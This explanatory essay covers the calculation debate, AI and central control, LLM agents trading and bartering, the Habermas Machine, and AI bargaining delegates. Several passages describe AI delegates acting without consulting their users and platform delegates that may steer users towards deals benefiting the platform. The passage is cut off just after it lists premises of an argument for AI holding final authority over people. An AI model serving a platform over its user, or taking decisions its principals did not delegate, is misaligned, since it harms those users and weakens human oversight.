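Suppose a planner can build a bridge with 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of labour, or with 600 tonnes and 90,000 hours. The first design saves 40,000 hours but takes 400 more tonnes of steel, so it is better only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 100 hours of labour in its other uses. In a market economy, a builder can compare the price of steel with wages. Mises argued that if the state owns all the steelworks and everything else used in production, nobody buys or sells steel, so no real price for it can form and the planner has no way to compare the steel with the labour.

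In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that the planner could find prices by trial and error. The planning board announces a price for steel, and managers treat it as they would a market price. The board raises the price if there is a shortage and lowers it if there is a surplus. Suppose at a price of p, users want 1,000 − 2p tonnes and steelworks offer 3p. The board starts at 100 and raises the price by 1 for every 10 tonnes of shortage.

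| Announced price | Tonnes wanted | Tonnes offered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| 150 | 700 | 450 | 250 |
| 175 | 650 | 525 | 125 |
| 187.5 | 625 | 562.5 | 62.5 |

The shortage halves each time, and the price approaches 200, where users want exactly as much steel as the steelworks offer. The board doesn't need to know why anyone wants steel or how the steelworks make it.

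Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the case for central planning assumes the relevant facts stay fixed and somebody already has them. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows about a lorry that will return half empty on Thursday, and a foreman knows which machine can run a little longer without breaking. The lorry would have left before a report about it reached central planners. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words.

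Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate without collecting all this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users buy less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Gogoll (2026) points out in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that Hayek's argument also depends on competition and property rights. If one company owned all the tin, a higher price might only mean that the company had decided to charge more.

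### Computing a plan and discovering what is possible

Many people read Hayek as saying that planning requires too much arithmetic. On that reading, faster computers weaken his argument every year. In 1967 Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*).

Computers can do much of the arithmetic of planning. Suppose a planner wants to deliver 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal. If each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, the country must produce about 110.5 tonnes of steel and 105.3 tonnes of coal. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) reports that a computer took 0.008 seconds to do similar calculations for 2,600 industries. But the planner still has to know how much coal a tonne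 of steel takes, and whether a better furnace would need less.

Hayek's followers make a different claim, that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computing can't replace this process of discovery. For example, nobody knows how many people would eat at a new kind of restaurant until somebody opens one. A baker who says she can't make bread more cheaply may find a way after a rival takes half her customers, and no computer could have collected that method before she thought of it.

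This is a stronger argument than the one about arithmetic, but it doesn't show that only markets can discover things. Hospitals test treatments, armies run exercises, and large companies try out products in a few shops. Evgeny Morozov, in New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, suggests that digital systems for gathering feedback could support new ways of discovering what people need. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, accept that followers of Mises and Hayek see the market as more than a calculator, but dispute their conclusion that technology makes no difference to planning. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

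Markets let many people try things without anyone's permission, and those people lose their own money if they are wrong. A planner could copy part of this by funding rival projects and closing those that fail. It would be harder for the planner to fund ideas it considers foolish, some of which turn out to be important.

A market can't simply take over the town's choice between X, Y and Z. Residents can't each buy their own project, so no market price shows what a project is worth to them. Governments fill this gap with standard measures, such as a fixed value for reducing the risk of a death. Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, argues that people's preferences don't always match such measures and that only the people involved have access to some of the relevant knowledge. If so, Hayek's problem applies to the council too, but his solution is of limited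 use to it. The council can still learn from the prices of steel and labour, and it could build a project in stages and see how residents use the first stage.

### Why AI might favour central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could remove the advantage of leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can turn local, tacit knowledge into data that a head office can own and copy, and it can increase how much information the head office can process. For example, a shopkeeper used to know best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a retailer with detailed sales records may now know better.

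Their model has a head office and two managers, who might each run a café. Before the business earns anything, each party decides how much effort to put into it, for example by learning a neighbourhood's tastes. No contract can specify this effort, so it depends on how much each party expects to get when they later divide the profit. Whoever owns a café is in a stronger position at that point.

Each party receives what it adds to the group, averaged over all the orders in which the three could join. The two managers can't do business without the head office, so a manager who joins before it adds only what she can earn alone. This happens in half of the orders. In a sixth of them, she joins after the head office but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last.

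Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds v when she works with the head office and only her own café is involved. Running both cafés together multiplies this by λ, which is at least 1. If she owns her café and works alone, the hour adds αv, where α is between 0 and 1. Leaving out the orders in which she joins last, which count the same either way, the hour brings her:

- λv/6 if the head office owns both cafés;
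- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own.

Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger reason to work if λ > 1 + 3α. It always gives the head office at least as strong a reason as before, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition holds only if running the cafés together makes her effort more than 60% more valuable.

In Hayek's case, a manager can't pass on what she knows. The head office then can't use a café without its manager, so when it works with only one manager, owning the second café adds nothing. Central ownership brings her only v/6, which is always less than v/6 + αv/2, so it is better for the managers to own their cafés. Once AI can copy her knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

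The second channel matters when there are many cafés. If there are N of them and the head office can process information about only K, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 4.8 if the head office can keep track of 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. Even when this condition fails, central ownership can be better if the head office's own effort is especially valuable.

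Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite retailing as early evidence. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

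But a firm can grow without taking decisions away from its local managers, so market shares are weak evidence on this point. Even a highly centralised retailer buys its goods at market prices and loses customers if it stocks the wrong things. A government that planned a whole economy would have neither source of information. The retail examples therefore suggest that central planning can work inside a market, but they don't show that it could replace one.

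### Objections to the case for central control

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that the same technology could move decisions outwards. He notes that a café chain's head office has tacit knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its cafés do is already in a manual. If AI copies the head office's skills, a café owner may no longer need the chain. AI could also let one person do work that used to take a department, and cheap access could spread these abilities widely. Goldfarb doubts that a model of a firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

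Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow from the centre to the branches. They still expect central control to prevail where coordination matters a lot and local managers can do little alone. So the disagreement is partly about whether coordination requires a single owner. Goldfarb's counterexample is the online platform Shopify, which gives small sellers shared tools for payments and logistics but leaves business decisions to them. The answer probably differs between industries. An electricity grid needs someone to balance it every second, while restaurants can share a booking system and make their other decisions independently.

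Boettke and Candela's argument leads to a different objection. Even if AI recorded everything a manager knows today, it would miss what she would have learned next year by running the café her own way. The model includes her effort to learn, so it captures part of this loss, but it leaves out ideas that would have worked but that the head office would have rejected.

Daron Acemoglu's objection would hold even if a planner had all the information it needed. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, he recalled the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation. Better AI would have made the extraction easier. Acemoglu added that AI may also weaken the case for markets, because a few companies build the leading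 models and much of humanity may get its information from the same one. He wants regulation to keep knowledge and power dispersed.

### A planner against a market in simulation

Fernández Salguero examined a program that compares central planning with markets in an artificial economy. The economy has 150 industries, 140 firms, and shocks such as cyberattacks and transport failures. A planner estimates demand with some error, calculates what every industry must produce, and prioritizes essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output to prices over ten rounds. A second market has smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. The program then combines eleven kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality and pollution, into one loss score, where lower is better.

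| Test | Planner | Market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner also won in 100 additional economies, and a search found no shocks that would make it lose. But much of its advantage comes from how the program places firms. It assigns them to industries at random, which leaves about 59 of the 150 industries without a firm on average, and no firm can move into an empty industry. In a real market, new firms would have a reason to enter an industry with no producers.

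The planner also receives accurate data on which industries supply which others and how much each can produce. Hayek argued that a planner would lack this kind of knowledge. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the simulation starts, so the planner can't do badly on that measure. The simulation doesn't include the "polycentric" systems in the paper's title, in which regional planners, councils and firms each have some authority.

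Fernández Salguero reports these flaws and doesn't claim that planning has won. The paper distinguishes four levels of evidence: the equations are solved correctly, the comparison is sound within the simulation, the simulation matches real data, and the results would still hold given politics and people's attempts to get around the rules. Fernández Salguero says the program reaches the first level and part of the second. A fair test would at least have to give the planner and the firms the same supply chains and let new firms enter.

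### AI agents that share information through prices

AI agents could trade with each other, so that prices combine what each of them knows, instead of helping a planner collect everyone's information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether this works by having three language models trade an asset that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Each model had private clues, and all the clues together revealed the answer. If the models drew the right conclusions from each other's trades, the price should have ended up close to 1 or 0.

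The experiment had four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, each trader had to work out only one other trader's clue. The hardest was a version of a puzzle about dirty faces. In a simple form, a teacher tells two children with muddy foreheads that at least one of them is muddy. Each sees the other's mud but not her own. If neither can say at first whether she is muddy, each can infer that she is, because otherwise the other child would have seen a clean forehead and known at once. Each trader similarly had to reason about what the others had learned from that trader's own actions.

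In the first 1,772 markets, which used eight models in January 2026, the median price of the correct answer was almost 1 at the two easier levels. It fell to 0.73 at the third level and to 0.5 at the hardest, which is no better than a guess. Experiments with people have found a similar limit of about two steps of reasoning about others. The medians don't show that a minority of markets ended with a high price on the wrong answer. Letting the agents talk, trade for longer or read about what had worked in earlier markets made no clear difference.

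Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the older ones at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but their prices tended to stay near 0.5 instead of moving to the wrong answer. This is an improvement, because someone who sees a price of 0.5 at least knows not to rely on it. Later models may also succeed at the hardest level.

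The experiment covers only part of Hayek's problem. The researcher had already put every clue into words and given it to a trader, so none of the knowledge was tacit or still undiscovered. Real markets also have many more than three traders.

### Signs that a forecast claims too much

Suppose a consultant tells the council, "Our AI, which is 90% accurate, predicts that free buses will cut car traffic by 12.4%." The council can find several problems with this claim without understanding the software.

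- It gives a single figure with no range. Even the trial with 2,000 residents had a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the decimal place is meaningless.
- It doesn't say what the AI was 90% accurate at. Predicting which residents drive today is much easier than predicting who would stop.
- It doesn't say what the 12.4% is measured against. If traffic would have fallen by 10% anyway because a factory is closing, the buses account for only a small part of the drop.
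- It doesn't say how people would adapt. The council should ask what the model assumes about crowded buses, and whether its data come from short trials or permanent changes.
- It doesn't mention any test that the AI could have failed. In Fernández Salguero's study the program passed all 44 of its own checks, but some of them were set to "true" in advance.
- It names no result that would prove it wrong.

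The consultant could have said instead: "We expect traffic after two years to be 2% to 9% lower than in similar towns that keep their fares. We tested the model on six towns whose data we had not used to build it, and it was badly wrong about one of them, where the buses were already full." This claim is less impressive, but the council could check it and would know to find out how full its own buses are.

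## Reaching agreement through AI mediators and bargaining agents

The members of group B could accept a reliable forecast of project X's effects and still oppose the project, because the forecast shows that they would lose 2 points each. The council could overrule them, but it might first look for a plan they would accept. An AI mediator could search for a proposal that the whole town supports. Alternatively, AI delegates could bargain on people's behalf over the terms, including payments.

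### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", one who meets each person privately before making a proposal to everyone. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

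1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average and usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on the judgements of earlier participants, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings, in which every person's vote counts equally. The result decides which statements the group sees.
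5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the winner becomes the group's draft.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the draft. The system uses the critiques to produce new statements in the same way, and the participants rank these too. Finally, they choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Under the Borda count, by contrast, adding a slightly worse copy of X changed the town's winner.

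Both models are specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The Chinchilla version did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that the researchers gave instructions but no special training. They expected that training a larger model in the same way would improve the results further, so the findings below probably understate how well a current system could write such statements.

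### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one of them, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as a human mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, since no professional mediators took part. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, which made people like them more, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

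Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first draft 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have liked a text they had worked on, so the researchers ran another test in which some of the new statements ignored the critiques, and participants ranked those lower.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. In a group of five split three to two, the gap is 20 points, and it rises to 60 if one person in the minority changes sides. The average gap grew by about 8 points after groups used the machine, equivalent to one such change in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. But in about 60% of discussions, participants said their view hadn't changed.

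Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to explain this effect, because groups became no less divided when 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator write a common statement, whether or not the mediator is an AI. The machine takes seconds instead of minutes and might handle hundreds of opinions, although the researchers tested it only with groups of no more than five people.

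A mediator could also reduce division by ignoring the minority. The researchers used the texts to estimate how close each statement was to each side's views. People in the minority made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revisions. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

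The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
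| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether the machine had pushed people in these directions and found no significant link between how far its statements leaned to one side and how many people moved to that side. This doesn't rule out a small bias. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine.

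It is also unclear how long any of these changes lasted, because participants gave their final views right after the discussions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments comparing AI systems with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI systems' effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later.

### Later tests of AI mediators

Later studies of AI mediators had mixed results, but they used different tasks, so they aren't direct replications. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people settle a dispute with an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI was better than the human at reducing negative emotion, but there was only weak evidence that it also helped people find solutions that were better for both sides.

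*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied groups of three deciding how to divide money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without an AI facilitator and with either of two versions of one. Participants also felt about equally well heard in all three cases. Both ratings were already high without a facilitator, so there was little room for improvement.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether groups could pick the best of several candidates when each member knew only some of the facts about them. When an AI addressed the whole group, members shared more of the facts in the best candidate's favour. When an AI helped members individually, they shared fewer of these facts but used them better. If at least one member of an individually helped group had enough information to favour the best candidate, the group nearly always chose that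 candidate. A mediator that gets people to share information may therefore still need to help them use it.

### Agreement on words and agreement on policy

All 100 residents could endorse a statement that the town should choose a project with wide benefits and treat everyone fairly, but the council still wouldn't know whether to build X, Y or Z. A system trained to win endorsement may favour vague statements like this, because every specific commitment gives someone a reason to object.

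Low and colleagues found signs of this problem on Habermolt, where AI delegates write and rank the statements. They compared ten ways of turning the opinions in a discussion into a single statement, using ten discussions. Two other language models rated how well each statement represented the delegates and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it. Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but the two models gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable. Asking a language model to be specific raised these scores to 3.9 and 2.9 but made the statements less representative. The two models' ratings differed widely on how much less, and no humans rated the statements.

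Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of what they agree and disagree about, and use it as a basis for later proposals. This is a reasonable goal for a mediator, but it means that high endorsement is weak evidence that a group has agreed on a policy.

Another objection is that the machine doesn't check facts. If the participants all believe that a policy will create a thousand jobs, the group statement may repeat the claim. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the machine can't moderate a discussion or keep it on topic. They recommend using it within a larger process that includes carefully selected participants, and note that citizens' assemblies also hear from experts. Their assembly left out expert testimony, so it didn't test whether people would still converge after hearing it.

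The participants also never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues accept that this loses body language and the chance to build relationships, but they think writing privately also prevents anyone from dominating the conversation and reduces the pressure to say what others want to hear. The loss probably matters more among residents of a town, who have to live with the decision and make future ones together, than among strangers recruited online.

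Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so the Habermas Machine, which optimises for it, may conflict with the theory it is named after. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, see the machine as an example of treating political problems as technical ones. This criticism is strongest when a conflict is about power or money. For example, if one group wants something built without paying another group, a better-worded statement won't remove the conflict between them.

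The participants in these experiments also had nothing to gain from the outcome. Tessler and colleagues say that people need to contribute in good faith. In a real dispute, a group could exaggerate its objections to try to move the revised statement toward its view, especially if it knew that revisions tend to give critics extra weight.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When people have something to gain, they can bargain over who gets how much. Suppose the residents can build X and pay each other, but only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they get the fallback. In 1950 John Nash asked which agreement would meet four conditions:

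- No other agreement is better for some people and worse for nobody.
- People in identical positions get identical results.
- Changing the scale on which one person's utility is measured doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing options that people wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome either.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. It chooses the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

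where uᵢ is person i's utility from the agreement and dᵢ is that person's utility from the fallback. This is the product rule from the council's list of welfare functions, but here the town can also use payments. If people can transfer points freely, the product is largest when everyone gains the same amount. For example, if two people share 10 points, an equal split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of 6 and 4 gives only 24.

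X produces 485 more points than doing nothing, or 4.85 for each of the 100 residents. To share this gain equally, each member of group A pays 7.15 points, each member of B receives 6.85 and each member of C receives 1.85. Unlike in the compensation test, the winners actually pay the losers.

The result changes if an earlier council has already chosen a project. If the fallback is Y, which produces 355 points, switching to X adds only 130 points, so each resident gets 1.3 points more than Y would have given them. The table shows the result under each fallback, with all gains measured against doing nothing.

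| Fallback | Points added by X | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 485 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Y | 130 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Z | 200 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| X | 0 | 12 | −2 | 3 |

In every row the town builds X, and everyone either agrees to the payments or has nothing left to negotiate. But a member of group B ends up with anywhere from −2 to 7.3 points, depending on what people can fall back on if the talks fail. Group B therefore has a reason to get Y approved before the bargaining starts, even if it expects the town to build X in the end.

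The result also depends on who does the bargaining. If each group sends one delegate and the three delegates share the 485 points equally, each group gets about 162. That is 4.0 points per member of A, 4.6 per member of B and 6.5 per member of C. The smallest group gains the most per person because its delegate has as much power to refuse as the others.

### Coase's argument

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts this way without a government choosing the outcome. Suppose a bakery earns an extra 300 dollars a week by running its machines at night, and the noise deprives its neighbours of sleep they value at 200 dollars. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bakery can pay them between 200 and 300 dollars to accept the noise. If the bakery has a right to make noise, the neighbours won't pay enough to stop it. The machines run at night either way, and the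 right only determines whether the neighbours are compensated. If the neighbours valued their sleep at 400 dollars instead, the machines would stop no matter who held the right.

The town's table follows the same pattern. X goes ahead under every fallback, while the payments vary.

This argument depends on several assumptions. Everyone must know who has which right, the parties must be able to enforce their agreement, and bargaining must cost almost nothing. The parties must also find the deals that benefit them, even though each may hide what it would accept. Finally, a person's wealth must not affect how much she would pay or accept.

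If bargaining costs more than an agreement is worth, the initial right determines what happens. Suppose the bakery and its neighbours would have to spend 150 dollars' worth of time each week to maintain an agreement that creates only 100 dollars of benefit. They won't make the agreement, so the bakery will run at night if it has the right to make noise, and stop if the neighbours have the right to quiet. Coase emphasised that real bargaining has such transaction costs. They are one reason governments set general rules about noise.

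### Bargaining through millions of AI delegates

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI delegates could lower these costs enough for people to bargain over conflicts that governments now settle with general rules. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his proposal, everyone has a delegate that learns their preferences, negotiates with other delegates and monitors the resulting deals.

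For example, a delegate might know that a child in its household has asthma. When a delivery truck's route is being planned, the delegate asks for a fee to let the truck use the street, and the truck's delegate compares this fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, the other delegates drop the fee. Unlike a general ban on trucks, which would treat harmless and harmful journeys alike, the fee depends on how much each journey matters to the people affected.

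Krier suggests settling some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by votes of equal weight rather than with money. He also thinks delegates could help people with little power act together. For example, if a factory wants to increase its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price.

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) analyses what would happen if AI agents greatly reduced transaction costs across the economy. It starts from Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets helps explain why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it. AI agents could lower that cost by comparing thousands of offers, negotiating with many sellers at once and checking that sellers deliver. They could also make it practical to use matching systems that need people to rank thousands of options.

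However, Shahidi and colleagues caution that markets may not work better. If applying for a job takes no effort, every applicant's agent can apply for every job, and employers have more trouble finding the right person. A personal letter also stops being a sign of interest once anyone can send a thousand. Firms may respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare, and may use what they learn about a buyer's preferences to charge that buyer more. It is therefore unclear whether people would be better off overall, and how buyers and sellers would divide the gains.

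Agents that are cheap to run also make it easier to create fake participants. Suppose someone in the town adds ten fake residents, each listed as gaining nothing from X. Splitting the 485 points equally among 110 names gives about 4.4 points each, and the cheat collects eleven shares, or 48.5 points. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identity checks as a defence, though these require many people and platforms to adopt a common system.

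### A barter experiment with AI agents

Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could coordinate without the institutions that people rely on. They gave each of several language-model agents one good and had it try to get a different one. The agents took one action per round and succeeded if they ended up with the goods they were trying to get.

Barter is difficult because two people rarely each want what the other has. Suppose Ann has apples and wants bread, Ben has bread and wants cheese, and Cara has cheese and wants apples. No two of them can both get what they want by swapping. To get bread, Ann has to trade her apples for Cara's cheese, which she doesn't want, and then trade the cheese for Ben's bread. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 1 with two agents to 28 with eight and 66 with twelve.

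The agents managed well in very small groups, but the success rate fell below 50% by the time there were 8 to 12 of them. Imas and Krishnan then tried other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter between pairs | Below 50% success with 8 to 12 agents |
| A central planner | Slightly better than barter |
| Credit, with agents giving each other IOUs | Some more trades, but no lasting improvement |
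| Money and an exchange with bids and offers | 100% success |

The agents never began using IOUs as money, although they said in conversation that this would be sensible. With money and an exchange, the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent dealt only with the exchange rather than with every other agent. In a run with eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

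Imas and Krishnan compare the planner's poor result with Hayek's criticism of central planning. But the planner in this experiment could see everything, so it didn't face Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge. An ordinary program with a list of who had what and who wanted what could have assigned the goods directly. The failure is therefore better evidence about the language models and the way they exchanged goods than about planning in general.

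The barter result is more useful because it suggests that easier communication isn't enough for AI agents to find good deals, and that they may also need someone to design rules and a marketplace. But better models may do better at barter, and the experiment had only 12 agents, far fewer than the millions Krier has in mind. The agents also traded goods that each could own separately, whereas an exchange can't give each resident a different town project.

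### Unequal wealth

Suppose trucks can use either of two streets, each with 20 households, and the fumes are equally harmful on both. Every household on the richer street asks for 2 dollars per truck, while every household on the poorer street asks for 50 cents because it needs the money. Drivers must pay 40 dollars to use the richer street but only 10 dollars to use the poorer one, so they all take the poorer one. Its residents prefer the money to cleaner air, but they breathe all the fumes.

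Wealth also affects how gains are divided. Suppose a rich person and a poor person can share 100 dollars only if they agree on a split. Every dollar is worth the same to the rich person, but the poor person values four times as much money only twice as much. Under the Nash solution, the rich person gets about 67 dollars and the poor person gets 33. The poor person needs the first few dollars so badly that she gives up a larger share to avoid getting nothing.

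Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash. His answers include equal votes on some issues and vouchers that give everyone access to a delegate. The vouchers would help people who can't afford a delegate, but the farmer would still need the cash just as badly. Equal votes would give him the same say as everyone else despite that need, as long as the town used them for the right questions, which it would have to choose before any bargaining began.

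### Unequal delegates

Krier expects that competition will make good delegates cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues are less certain. If a delegate negotiates better when it uses more computing power, its price could rise with the amount at stake, and people with more money could buy a larger advantage. They also distinguish delegates that people bring themselves from those a platform provides. A platform's delegate may be more convenient and have more information about the market, but it may also steer its user towards deals that benefit the platform.

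Unequal patience could have a large effect on how people divide the gains from a deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both. If both lose 1% per round, they split the gains almost equally. If the side that makes the first offer loses 1% and the other loses 10%, the first side gets about 92%. An AI delegate can negotiate for longer than a person without getting tired, so someone without one might give in sooner. But a delegate's stamina doesn't make its user's needs less urgent, so a tenant who needs a flat by Friday still has to accept an offer by then.

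Delegates also have to know what their users want. On Habermolt, opinions that delegates wrote without consulting their users were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.65 (the maximum is 1). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. More background information about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

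Habermolt users could correct their delegates, but only 8 of the 91 whose delegates had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some may have been satisfied with what their delegate wrote, while others may never have looked, even though the platform sent weekly emails asking them to review an action. If a bargaining delegate made a mistake, its user could lose money before noticing.

### Hold-outs and private information

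If a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for more. Suppose 100 homeowners must all agree before a developer can build, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing any price the developer could afford. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest price she would accept, and software combines these prices into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that this makes honesty the best strategy, because a homeowner who overstates her price could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase the payment.

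This doesn't hold for a homeowner whose number sets the price. Suppose the club has ten owners and the developer would pay each up to 100,000 dollars. Nine would accept 20,000, and the tenth needs 40,000. If the club asks for the highest minimum, everyone gets 40,000. The tenth owner could instead enter 90,000, and the deal would still go through at that price. Overstating her minimum is risky only because she doesn't know the developer's limit.

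The club could remove this incentive by collecting the numbers after the developer names a price, because no owner could then raise the price by lying. But the developer might offer 30,000 to save money and lose a deal that would have benefited everyone. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified this problem in voluntary deals between people with secrets, and faster bargaining doesn't solve it. Krier wants delegates to use encryption to keep their users' sensitive information private. That would protect people from exploitation, but it would also preserve the secrets that make bargaining fail.

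He proposes two further safeguards against people who demand absurd prices. One is a tax on the price they claim. At 1%, an owner who says she would sell only for $10 million pays $100,000 a year. The tax discourages bluffing, but it also penalises an owner who has lived in her house all her life and really wouldn't sell for less.

The other safeguard requires people who veto a project to compensate everyone who loses as a result. Suppose group B blocks X and the town builds Y instead. B would owe groups A and C 410 points, as much as it would pay for the same switch under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. That is about 11.7 points per member, for a project worth only 6 points to each of them. B's members would do better to accept X and lose 2 points each. This safeguard stops hold-outs, but it does so by taking away B's right to refuse a project that harms it.

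### Enforcing the agreement

A deal also fails if people don't keep their promises. Krier suggests holding payments in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until both sides have done their part, and using reputation systems and courts for the rest. In the town, group A could pay the full 286 points into a fund before construction begins. Escrow would work well for a single payment, but it would be harder to use if X makes noise for thirty years and nobody knows in advance how much.

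Holding a government to its promises is harder still. Krier cites what Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem, which is that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. A future council could close the fund or allow more noise than group B had agreed to. Krier answers that public records would make such a betrayal more damaging to the council, and that AI could audit the government's spending and look for signs of corruption. These measures would help residents notice a broken promise, but residents would still need a court or an election to act on it.

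Krier therefore keeps a role for the state, which would enforce contracts, protect basic rights and prohibit actions too dangerous to put a price on, such as making a pandemic virus. He also accepts that bargaining can't determine who starts with which rights, and he leaves changes to those rights to democratic politics. For example, the town would have to decide whether group B was entitled to refuse X before delegates could work out what group A should pay for it.

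## Deciding who has the final say

AI delegates can work out what group A should pay for project X only after somebody has decided whether group B may refuse it. That decision binds all 100 residents, including those who dislike it. At present the council makes it, and residents can vote the council out. Some people think an AI system should have this final say, at least on questions where it knows more than any councillor. Their argument has four premises:

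1. Some public decisions are better than others, whatever people happen to think of them.
2. An AI can identify the better decisions more reliably than voters or politicians can.
3. The AI will pursue those decisions as instructed.
4. Better judgement justifies authority over other people.

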